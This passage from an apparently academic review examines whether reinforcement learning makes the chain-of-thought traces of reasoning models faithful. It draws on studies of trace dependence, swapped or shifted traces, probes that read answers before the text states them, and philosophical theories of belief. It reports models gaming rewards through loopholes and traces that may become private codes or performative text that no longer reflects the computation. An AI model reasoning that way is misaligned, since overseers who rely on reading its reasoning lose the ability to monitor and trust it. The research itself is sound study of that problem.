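CIR also has a loophole. It rises whenever the model is less likely to give its final answer early, so a model could earn the reward by becoming unable to answer until the trace is complete, whatever the trace contains. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a similar problem. Rewarding dependence on the trace brought no measurable improvement over rewarding accuracy, or even over the untrained model. The paper suggests this is because disturbing a trace affects the model mainly by breaking the expected format.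 A model can therefore come to depend on having some reasoning present without depending on its content. Three training runs with the same accuracy reward also differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did, so small differences between single runs are weak evidence.

Other researchers reward well-supported traces. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) used questions that require combining facts from several documents. They call a step faithful if the necessary evidence supports it, and they use a second model to check each step. When a response does better than its group, only the supported steps get credit, and when it does worse, only the unsupported steps get blame. Among the four responses about the zeros, response B would get no credit for its nonsense about multiples of 4, and response D would get no blame for its correct counts.

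FaithRL raised the share of supported steps written by Qwen2.5-7B from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while standard GRPO did not meaningfully improve it. Yet the two methods produced almost the same rate of correct responses across three sets of questions, 82.4% for FaithRL and 82.8% for GRPO. A reward for correctness would hardly distinguish between these models, although their traces differ greatly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) likewise reports that search agents trained on outcomes often reason unfaithfully when their answers are right, and adds rewards for agreement between the retrieved information, the reasoning and the answer. Neither supported steps nor this agreement shows that the answer relied on the trace, since a model can cite the right document for an answer it had already chosen.

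### Text that a model doesn't need but still follows

Models that answer questions about images can get the answer directly from the image instead of from their reasoning text. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about counting and spatial relations. They use "faithfulness" more narrowly than usual, to mean that the conclusion of the trace matches the final answer. As training went on, accuracy rose while this agreement generally declined. A mismatch is good evidence that the answer did not follow from the text's stated conclusion. Even when the two match, though, the model may have reached both from the image.

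Rewarding only answers that were correct and matched the trace restored the agreement. This reward worked badly when Zhao and colleagues also added true and false captions to the training questions to make the model harder to mislead. The model then earned rewards by following the true captions, without learning to tell them from the false ones.

Zhao and colleagues also examined five published models that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. Across 25 comparisons, suppressing the reasoning never lowered accuracy by more than 2.25 points, but starting the trace with a false line of reasoning often lowered it seriously. Removing the text and replacing it with something misleading are different tests, so a model's result on one doesn't establish how it will do on the other.

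Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, ran both tests before and after training. Their models write an assessment of a picture's quality and give it a score, and the reward depends on how well the scores agree with people's average ratings. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' scores and those ratings on one set of images, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the last column, each trained model uses the traces of its untrained version, and vice versa.

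| Model | Own trace | Trace about another image | Meaningless filler | Other version's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 7B, trained | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 32B, untrained | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 32B, trained | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

None of the models needs a meaningful trace, since replacing it with filler does almost no harm. But the untrained models follow whatever assessment the trace contains, even when it describes a different picture. Training largely removed this tendency in the 7B model but only weakened it in the 32B model. It also produced better traces, which greatly improve the untrained models' scores. A model can therefore write more useful traces while relying on them less.

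The 32B model's own traces seem to add very little to its correlation, which is 0.82 with them and 0.81 with meaningless filler in their place. Li and colleagues conclude that the trace carries most of the model's improvement, because the correlation drops to 0.66 when the model has to use the untrained version's traces. The filler result suggests instead that those poor traces lower the correlation.

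Training can also strengthen reliance on text unrelated to reasoning. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added a note to each question saying that the picture came from a good or a bad source, and made the note match the human ratings for about 90% of the training images. The trained model's correlation was 0.88 with matching notes and −0.03 with reversed notes.

### Do finished reasoning models rely more on their steps?

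The main evidence on the other side comes from *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), a comparison of 16 finished models. Basu and Chakraborty removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed. On school mathematics problems, it changed 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and over 90% for two DeepSeek-R1 models, but only 9% for GPT-5.4 and 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their reasoning steps.

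This conclusion goes well beyond the data. The models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, and Basu and Chakraborty classify Grok-4's reasoning mode as trained without reinforcement learning because of how the model behaves. That assumes part of what they want to show. DeepSeek made the R1 models with 32 and 70 billion weights by training smaller models to imitate the full R1's output, so their scores may reflect supervised training more than reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not release the raw traces of its reasoning models, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* points out. The sentences that Basu and Chakraborty removed from o4-mini's reasoning must therefore have come from the text shown to users, which is not the text that OpenAI's training acted on most directly.

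Some of the numbers are also hard to believe. When o4-mini had to classify a film review as positive or negative from a single sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, while guessing would have matched about half the time. The model probably often gave no usable answer when its reasoning looked incomplete, and the test may have counted that as a changed answer. The MATH results are better evidence that training can increase reliance, because they come from measuring one model over the course of training.

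### Was the text tested by success?

Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that reinforcement learning might encourage faithful traces, but "the chances are not very high." The experiments are consistent with his doubt, but most of them measure reliance or support, which differ from faithfulness because a model can rely on a sentence that misdescribes what it is doing.

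Success tested the reasoning text on the MATH problems, where the answer came to depend more on that text as accuracy rose. There is little sign that it did so on the ReasoningGym tasks that models learned equally well without writing any reasoning.

Results from the image models suggest that how strongly training encourages reliance on the reasoning text can change during a single run. Switching the untrained 7B model to the trained version's traces raises the correlation from 0.60 to 0.88, so better text would have brought more reward at the start. For the trained model, the choice between the same two kinds of trace changes the correlation by only about 0.01. The pressure to improve the text seems to have almost disappeared as the model learned to score pictures without it. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues tested how models use traces after training, not during it, and a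 correlation over many images is only a rough substitute for the chance of a reward on one.

If it is right, the two philosophical views of content lead to different conclusions about the same sentence. On a historical view like Millikan's, a remark about blur in the trained 7B model's trace may still have the function that earlier success gave it. On Dokic and Engel's view, the test is whether this score's success depends on the remark now, and the model would have given much the same score without it.

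## Can written tokens be a belief, and must they mean what they say?

A remark about blur that hardly affects a score is a poor candidate for a belief. But many tokens in a trace do affect what follows. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) makes a good argument that only tokens can carry a belief from one step of a language model's work to the next, and adds that they can do this without having their usual English meaning.

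### The text as the model's memory

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They could still solve a long problem by writing down intermediate results and using them later. An observer would not see the mental arithmetic between words and might misread private abbreviations.

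In a language model, let S₀ be the user's question and let M be the network together with the random draw that picks a token. Then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Because M receives only the sequence so far, Levy and colleagues conclude that nothing else carries information between steps. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, gives an everyday illustration. A chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, but if the user deletes the insult from the conversation, no grudge remains.

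Written tokens therefore have much of what Whyte's principle requires of a belief. They last, they can help cause the answer, and the model can use them for several purposes. Once it has written that there are four multiples of 25 up to 100, it can use that 4 in its sum, in a check of the sum and in a later answer. The token can also settle what the activations left open. If the network gives "24" a probability of 0.6 and "25" a probability of 0.4, only the random draw decides which number it goes on to use.

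A mathematical argument also supports the importance of text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A calculation in which each step depends on the previous one can require more layers than the network has. Levy and colleagues cite theorems by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, and by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, which prove that writing intermediate tokens extends what a transformer can compute. For example, if someone repeatedly swaps five cups, computer scientists widely believe that no transformer of fixed depth can track an arbitrarily long series of swaps in one pass. If it writes down the order of the cups after each swap, every step is easy. The theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a person could read the resulting tokens.

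### What the tokens determine without stating

The whiteboard analogy leaves out the activations from earlier positions, which a transformer also uses when it processes a token. These activations, usually stored in a key-value cache, may hold results that the model never wrote. For example, the model might work out the number of multiples of 25 while processing the question and use it later, even though the number never appears in the trace.

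Levy and colleagues answer that the cache only saves time and adds no information, because the network could recompute every activation from the tokens. This is correct, but it doesn't follow that the tokens carry the unwritten result, because a text can determine far more than it means. The question about the zeros, for example, has only one possible answer, but it doesn't state that the answer is 24.

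Buckner describes an experiment in which Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small models to write a row of dots before answering. With the dots, the models reached between 94% and 100% accuracy on two artificial tasks that they couldn't solve without them. Pfau and colleagues then froze the rest of the network and retrained only its last attention layer, which gathers information from earlier positions. Accuracy rose as they gave this layer access to more dots, so the activations at those positions apparently held useful results. The text could not have carried these results, because every dot is the same token.

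But activations can't replace written tokens entirely. Activations in one layer feed only into higher layers, even at later positions, so a chain of dependent calculations can pass through the layers only once, however many dots the model writes. To run a new result through the layers from the bottom, the model has to put that result into a token. Dots can help with work the network can do in parallel, but they would not let it follow the cups through a very long series of swaps.

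### When "24" means fourteen

Levy and colleagues illustrate their second claim, that tokens need not have their ordinary meaning, with the Catalan numbers. These count, among other things, the ways of putting brackets in a product. Each one depends on those before it:

Cₙ = Σ Cᵢ Cₙ₋₁₋ᵢ, with i running from 0 to n − 1 and C₀ = 1

The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A function that writes out this list needs the earlier entries to compute the next one. For example, it computes 42 as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The list includes the results but omits the multiplications. It could also omit some results: a function that computed two numbers at a time and wrote only the second would write 1, 5, 42, using 14 to compute 42 without writing it.

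Now suppose a function adds ten to every number before writing it. Its list reads 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts ten from the earlier entries, computes the next number, and adds ten before writing it. At the end it subtracts ten from the last entry and answers 42. Every entry is wrong if read as an ordinary numeral, but the function gets the right answer every time.

A success theorist would ask how the function uses the "24" in this list. It multiplies as though the number were 14 when computing every later entry, and if someone asked for the fifth Catalan number, it would subtract ten and answer 14. All of these actions succeed because the number is 14. The theorist can therefore count the written "24" as the bearer of the content fourteen, even though its ordinary reading is wrong.

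Mathematics is a slightly awkward example because success conditions are more informative when the facts can vary, and the fifth Catalan number has to be 14. Suppose instead that a model counts the boxes on a shelf and writes down the count plus ten. It then subtracts ten and orders enough boxes to bring the stock to 30. If it writes "24", it orders 16. That order is right if there are 14 boxes, but if there are 24, the shop ends up with ten too many.

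"24" can mean fourteen even if it does so only because the system subtracts ten when it reads it. Ordinary numerals also depend on how people read them, and Millikan's theory makes a representation's content depend on whatever uses it. But the example doesn't show that only the text carries the belief. After subtracting ten, the system has a 14 somewhere in its working, and actions based on that 14 succeed under the same condition.

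### Traces from the wrong maze

The shifted list is imaginary, but researchers have trained real models on traces whose ordinary reading is false. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. They solved each maze with A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the number of rows and columns between the cell and the goal. Their traces list every cell that A* puts on its list of places to explore and every cell it finishes with. A program can check each of these operations exactly, which is impossible for most reasoning in English.

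Valmeekam and colleagues trained three networks of about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes. The first learned only from the mazes and their solutions. The second also learned to write the correct A* trace before each solution. The third learned from shuffled traces, so each maze was followed by a different maze's trace and then by its own correct solution. They later trained Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned from ordinary text, in the same three ways on 50,000 mazes, with the traces in English. The table shows how often each model found a legal path through mazes of the type it had trained on and of two other types.

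| Model and training | Same type | Long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| From scratch, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| From scratch, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, solutions only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

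For the networks trained from scratch, a trace from the wrong maze was about as useful as the right one, and far better than none. No trace from the swapped network passed the check. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks on a second type of maze, with loops, the swapped network solved 89.1% of such mazes, compared with 56.2% for the network trained on correct traces. The advantage remained when they changed the initial weights or the shuffle.

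The swapped traces are probably not a code like the shifted list. Every entry in that list depends on the true number, but shuffling removes any connection between trace and maze, so nothing in this training would have led the network to put information about the maze into the trace. The network must have found the path with activations it computed from the maze itself. The trace may have helped as dots do, by providing more positions at which to compute, or learning to write search traces may have taught the network how the cells of a grid connect. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

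Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the networks further with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. The swapped network in the table improved from 83.3% to 99.5% on its own type of maze, still without producing a valid trace. The network that had learned correct traces for mazes with loops improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The traces could now be a private code, because the reward can select traces for their effect on the answer. But accuracy can also rise without the reward favoring particular traces, and the checking program can't distinguish a useful code from useless text because it would reject both.

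The check is also strict, since one wrong operation in a trace of thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid. A more informative figure is that in about 8% of all responses from the network in the table's second row, the trace followed every rule of A* but the final path was not the one the trace led to.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports similar results for school mathematics. Small networks trained on swapped traces solved 82% of problems like those in their training but never wrote a valid trace. Networks trained only on valid traces still wrote invalid ones for 31.6% of their correct answers to the hardest problems. The paper notes that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

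The results for Qwen3-8B look different. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five types of maze tested, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on four. In mazes with long corridors, correct traces raised accuracy by about 21 points and swapped ones lowered it slightly. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the others, since training on swapped traces left the model far better than it was before any maze training, when it solved 1.3% of the first type. But training on solutions alone also left it far better. The meaning of the trace seems to matter more for a model that has already learned English, although this was a single set of training runs.

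### Is a trace a thought?

Some of the same researchers argue that people should stop calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking". In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) warn that these names create false trust. They cite their own study in which people were more likely to accept wrong answers when they also saw a trace or a summary of it. They claim only that a trace need not have a readable meaning, and that any meaning people find may be a coincidence inherited from the training data.

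They criticize DeepSeek, for example, for treating the word "aha" in a trace as a sign of sudden insight. They argue that the model has no internal state that could suddenly change, and that its computation after the word differs from its computation before it only because the input is one token longer. They are right that "aha" doesn't prove insight. But a written "4" also adds only one token, and the answer may depend on it. The network must also have computed something that made "aha" likely at that point.

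Their alternative is to treat the trace as an addition A to the prompt for a task T, which makes a solution more likely:

P(solution | T + A) > P(solution | T)

The added text does not have to make sense. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati compared it to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI took the opposite view in the same article, saying that the company's model reasons as a human would.

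The formula resembles Nanay's but makes a different comparison. Nanay compares how likely success is when a representation is correct and when it is incorrect, whereas Kambhampati and colleagues compare how likely it is with and without a text. A row of dots can meet their condition on every problem, whatever the answer is, so the dots don't represent any particular state of the world. If a model uses a written count of the multiples of 25, however, the count helps when it is right and misleads when it is wrong. Being useful is therefore not enough to make a text a belief. Success also has to depend on whether something is the case, which researchers can investigate by editing what a trace states and observing the answer.

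### Ordinary language as the easiest code

Levy and colleagues themselves suggest why the text a pretrained model writes might usually have its ordinary meaning. The model has learned from vast amounts of human text, in which conclusions follow from the ordinary meaning of the written steps. A private code would go against those learned patterns or require extra computation. A model that wrote "24" for fourteen would have to translate it before using anything it had learned about the number 14.

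Buckner describes an explanation of reasoning traces by Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman that supports the same conclusion. They propose that intermediate steps join facts that never appeared together in training. Suppose some texts mention which river a town stands on and others mention which sea the river flows into, but none mentions both the town and the sea. A model can connect the town to the sea by writing the river's name. This works because the name has the same associations in the trace as in the training texts, and it would lose them if the model used it as code for something else.

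The direct evidence is more limited. The Qwen3-8B mazes support the idea, and *Shape of Thought* (2025) partly supports it. *Shape of Thought* found that models can learn more from a stronger model's traces than from human solutions, even when all of those traces end in wrong answers. Paraphrasing the human solutions in wording closer to the model's own made them more useful. Familiar text evidently helps, and text can be familiar without being true. But the paper suggests that many of the wrong traces also helped because they contained valid steps.

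Work on arithmetic suggests that numbers matter more than the prose around them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that removing everything except numbers and symbols from traces did little harm. Models could also be trained to store each number in a special token instead of ordinary numerals, and these models did better at multiplying five-digit numbers but worse on problems with larger values. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) likewise reports that removing all the prose from finished traces lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, whereas the numbers and the stated answer were indispensable. A model that reads a stated answer may simply copy it, so this result is weaker evidence about the reasoning.

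If traces helped only by giving the network more positions to compute at, longer traces should generally be better. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang (2026) compared shorter and longer traces that the same model wrote for the same question, following the same plan. The study covered 25 models, and the extra tokens made almost no difference to those trained independently as reasoners. Where longer traces helped other models, the gain was associated with sentences that checked the work.

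Pretrained models plausibly use words mostly in their ordinary sense, but outcome rewards do not guarantee that they will continue to. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues, its accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it to write readable English. This suggests that the text that works best for a model may be hard for people to read. It does not show that the model's words have private meanings, because English and Chinese are both ordinary languages, and a bilingual person might also mix them when taking notes.

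### Inner speech

People also talk themselves through problems. Buckner contrasts two psychologists' views of small children who talk to themselves. Jean Piaget thought this was an immature form of conversation that children outgrow, while Lev Vygotsky thought it helps them solve problems and gradually turns into silent inner speech.

One of Buckner's examples is that children in many cultures remember how to tie their shoelaces by learning rhymes about rabbit ears and animals going under logs. The rhyme is literally about animals, but a child who follows it succeeds only if the laces end up tied. A success theorist could say that the "ears" represent loops, just as "24" represents fourteen in the shifted list. So in people too, words can guide action through something other than their literal meaning. The child, unlike the function, can usually explain what the ears stand for.

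Inner speech can help someone think without carrying a belief. Buckner cites the philosopher Andy Clark's list of six ways language helps thinking, which include extending memory, directing attention and providing symbols to recombine. Recombining symbols requires words with content, but almost any familiar sound might direct attention. Similarly, one token in a reasoning trace may store a number, while another only gives the network an extra position for computation.

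Experiments suggest that inner speech is useful but not essential. Adults who have to repeat distracting sentences get worse at orienting themselves when this requires combining the shape of a room with other cues. People who report little inner speech do worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but switch between tasks about as well as others. Buckner concludes that people can reason in several media, including images. A model that can compute with dots also has at least one alternative to meaningful text.

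In one respect, text is a better candidate for a belief in a model than inner speech is in a person. A person's memories and aims persist between words, while a model has to recover everything from its tokens, whether or not they count as part of an extended mind. But something still has to interpret the tokens. Buckner discusses a similar objection by Peter Langland-Hassan, who doubts that inner speech can be a string of imagined sounds and also carry its own interpretation. Other philosophers reply that inner speech can have content if the right systems of attention and control regulate it. Buckner suggests testing this with agents that combine a language model with separate parts for perception, memory and action. He thinks that if those parts cannot make proper use of the text, it may not count as a step in reasoning.

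## Do activations hold the answer before the text states it?

A written token can affect the answer only through the activations that the network computes from it. If those activations already contain the answer before the model writes any reasoning, the text may be a late report of a belief already present in them. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of this in *Reasoning Theater*. They found that two large reasoning models often had an answer to factual questions before they began to reason, although they still wrote traces that compared the options as if the question were open.

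### Three ways to predict an answer

The two models were DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Both answered multiple-choice questions with four options from two collections. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At points throughout each trace, Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the letter that the model would eventually choose. They used three methods:

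- A probe made a prediction from the model's activations up to that point.
- Forced answering ended the reasoning there and recorded the probability the model gave each letter.
- A text monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and named the letter it pointed to, or gave no answer if there was no clear sign. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

A linear probe, which uses one token position at a time, predicted R1's answers to MMLU questions only 31.85% of the time on average across the trace, compared with about 25% for guessing. An attention probe, which learns which positions to use and combines them, reached 87.98%. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model does not keep its answer at every position. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso did succeed with linear probes in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, but they applied them only to the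 last token before the trace. The two results are compatible, because an answer can be readable at one position without being copied to all the later ones. If activations carry the belief, they probably do so in a pattern spread over several positions.

A powerful probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To check this, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random answers, and it did no better than chance. But this check is weak, because any probe trained on random answers would fail on new questions.

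Forced answering is better evidence because it doesn't involve a probe, but it has a different weakness. The network might compute the answer only when prompted for it, just as a person may not think of 56 until asked for 7 times 8. Probing and forced answering together are more convincing than either alone.

### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were well above chance from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could identify R1's answer from the text. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident of option B before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. But on GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy for R1 and improved together.

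Boppana and colleagues summarize the difference as a performativity rate. They divide each trace into twentieths, measure how steeply each method's accuracy is rising in each part, and average the gap:

rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

They calculate a second rate using forced answering instead of the probe. The table also includes early-stopping results from *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the team works. In these tests, the trace ended once the probe was confident enough (95% for R1), and the probe's prediction became the answer.

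| Model and questions | Rate, probe | Rate, forced answering | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The rate is the slope of the monitor's accuracy over the trace minus the slope of the probe's, so a rate of 0.417 does not mean that 41.7% of the reasoning was for show. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.8 to 1 and the monitor's from 0.3 to 1, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.7, and the rate is 0.5. If both rise by the same amount, the rate is zero, even if the probe is ahead the whole time. R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA therefore means that the monitor and the probe improved at almost the same pace, though the probe was still somewhat ahead.

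The savings are easier to interpret. On MMLU, about two thirds of R1's tokens came after the point where the probe could give nearly as good an answer as the full trace. (The abstract of the paper's conference version still gives a saving of up to 80%, but the results in its main text agree with Goodfire's figure.)

GPT-OSS still showed the effect on hard GPQA questions, at about half its MMLU rate. The GPQA rate is less reliable because the probe was trained only on MMLU and predicted GPT-OSS's answers to GPQA questions just 51% of the time, compared with 68% for R1.

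How difficult a question is also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Early in the trace, the answers to MMLU questions were harder to read from these models' activations. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. A small model seems to need written reasoning for questions that a large one can answer from memory.

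Outcome rewards help explain why models keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that these rewards encourage relevant, well-supported text because it helps the model reach right answers, but give the model no reason to be brief or to state its answer early. The policy gradient also does little to discourage the extra text when it is harmless.

### "Wait" and "aha"

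Reasoning models often write that they have noticed a mistake or had a sudden insight. These statements would not reflect changes in belief if they were just as common when the activations had pointed to one answer all along. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU. Such statements appeared about once every 50 steps in these traces, compared with once every 22 steps in the others. The difference was similar for GPT-OSS.

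The words therefore seem to have some connection with real uncertainty. The paper's abstract overstates this connection when it says that changes of course occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. Even the traces with constant high confidence had nearly half as many changes of course per step as the others.

It is also unclear whether the text or the activations change first. When R1 answered MMLU questions, it was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This pattern did not hold on GPQA, and in GPT-OSS the text tended to change before the probe's prediction did. The results also depended on how many steps Boppana and colleagues counted as close together.

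In one example, R1 had to say what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe reached about 90% confidence in the answer that would be right in Python 2. R1 mentioned the difference between the versions at step 38 of its trace, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time. The activations held an answer early on, but R1 finally gave a different one.

### Where other models settle on an answer

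Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the commitment point, the place in a trace after which the model's forced answer no longer changes. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and measured the model's confidence in it. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, they put the commitment point at the sentence where

pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

is largest. In GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller relative of the model above, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually made most of the difference.

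Across four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science, Google's Gemma 4 26B often settled on its answer after only 13% to 23% of the trace, while GPT-OSS 20B took 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the problem, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasize difficulty. But the two teams studied different traces. Scalena and colleagues excluded every problem that a model could already solve without reasoning, which is where one would expect the most performative text.

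The commitment point is also weaker evidence for activations than it may seem. Before it, the model does not reliably give its final answer even when forced to answer. One more sentence changes that, perhaps only because the sentence contains the result. For example, after a model writes that 20 and 4 make 24, its forced answer may switch to 24 because it can now read the number in the trace. The unnecessary text that follows, however long, does not show that the activations held the answer before the text stated it.

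When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers after the commitment point in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on competition problems, the answer changed 28% of the time. Their term for this later text, "epiphenomenal", is therefore too strong, since it means that the text has little or no influence on the answer. Like the image models, GPT-OSS 20B can be misled by text that it doesn't need. Scalena and colleagues do warn against concluding that the later text has no function, since they measured only its effect on a forced answer.

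Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the text with the activations step by step in nine open models. They used a logit lens, which applies the network's final scoring stage to activations from earlier layers to see which token they would predict. They counted the model as committed at a step if the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text by that step. The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps.

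According to Li, Yang and colleagues, 58% of the mismatches they detected were "confabulated" steps, in which the text continued but the probability of the answer hardly moved. Many of the roughly 168,000 mismatches overlap, so this does not mean that 58% of a typical trace came after the model had committed to an answer. When they cut a trace at one of these steps, the answer tended to be right about 8 percentage points more often than when they cut it at a random step. This suggests that many of these steps come after the useful work.

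The measurements have several problems, though. The logit lens tracked only the correct answer, so a model that had settled on a wrong one would seem undecided. A trace counted as reaching the answer at the first mention of it, even in a list of the options. Some results are also hard to believe. On a harder version of MMLU, text and activations agreed on 89.5% of steps for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 19.3% for the 14-billion version and 89.7% for the 32-billion version. The drop at 14 billion seems more likely to come from a quirk of the method than from a real difference in faithfulness.

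In the most relevant type of mismatch, the activations favour the answer at least two steps before the text states it. This type made up only 1.4% of detections, perhaps because it can occur only once in a trace, while other mismatches recur at many steps.

The relation to difficulty is unclear here too. Agreement averaged about 78% on GPQA and 27% on ProsQA, a planning test. It tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy most, the opposite of what the MMLU and GPQA results would suggest, but this correlation depended heavily on ProsQA. There is therefore good evidence that activations hold the answer before the text states it when a large model can answer from memory, but much less evidence for problems it has to work through.

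### A belief or a readiness to answer?

Even on the easy questions, it isn't clear that the activations contain a belief about the subject. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes to predict which letter the model would choose, whether or not that letter was correct, so a probe might detect only a disposition to write "B" rather than a belief about what "New World Order" means.

A belief can be a kind of disposition, as with Ramsey's chicken. But on Whyte's principle, a belief has to combine with different desires to produce different actions. Suppose someone asks the model to choose a wrong option. If it believes that B is right, the belief should remain and lead it to avoid B, whereas a mere readiness to write "B" should disappear. Reordering the options would be another test, because the letter should change while the belief stays the same.

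*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for this kind of question, each a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for an internal mark that a model uses to tag a claim as true or false and then to decide what to write.

The first is accuracy, meaning that the claims the pattern marks as true should mostly be true, at least on subjects where the model ought to know the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this with an idea familiar from success semantics, that if a model has beliefs, its true ones should help explain why it performs well. The attention probe's 87.98% measures agreement with the model's own answer, not accuracy in this sense. When a model is usually right, the two figures will be close, so the questions it gets wrong are more informative. On those questions, a pattern that marks the truth should sometimes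 point to the right option, whereas one that only anticipates the model's answer should point to the wrong option the model goes on to choose.

Coherence requires the pattern to be logically consistent. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should also work for combinations of claims. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier tests of probes that other researchers had trained to detect true statements. On common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the tests included negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that accompanied truth in the original sentences. The answer probes are coherent only in a trivial way, because their probabilities for the four letters add up to 1 by design and a letter has no negation.

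Herrmann and Levinstein also ask for uniformity, meaning that a model should represent truth the same way across subjects, so that one decoding method works for all of them. The R1 probe does fairly well by this standard. Trained on MMLU, it predicted 68% of R1's answers on GPQA, and further training on GPQA brought almost no improvement. But both question sets use the letters A to D, so the probe may have found a uniform way of encoding letters. Scalena and colleagues also trained probes on mathematics that worked on logic and science problems, but those probes predict whether a model has settled on an answer, which it can do just as firmly when the answer is false.

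The last standard is use, which means the model should tend to use the pattern as it would use a belief when it generates text. A probe cannot establish this because it only reads activations. Researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* takes this approach and reports that an early answer in Gemma 2 9B influences the final one.

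### When does a pattern represent something?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks a more basic question, which is when an internal state represents anything, whether or not it amounts to a belief. According to Yetman, a state represents some feature if it meets four conditions:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
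- Exploiting it enables behaviour related to the feature that is robust, meaning that small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it.
- The state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman takes these conditions to be sufficient together, without claiming that each is necessary.

The first condition has a precise meaning. The information that two variables X and Y carry about each other is

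I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

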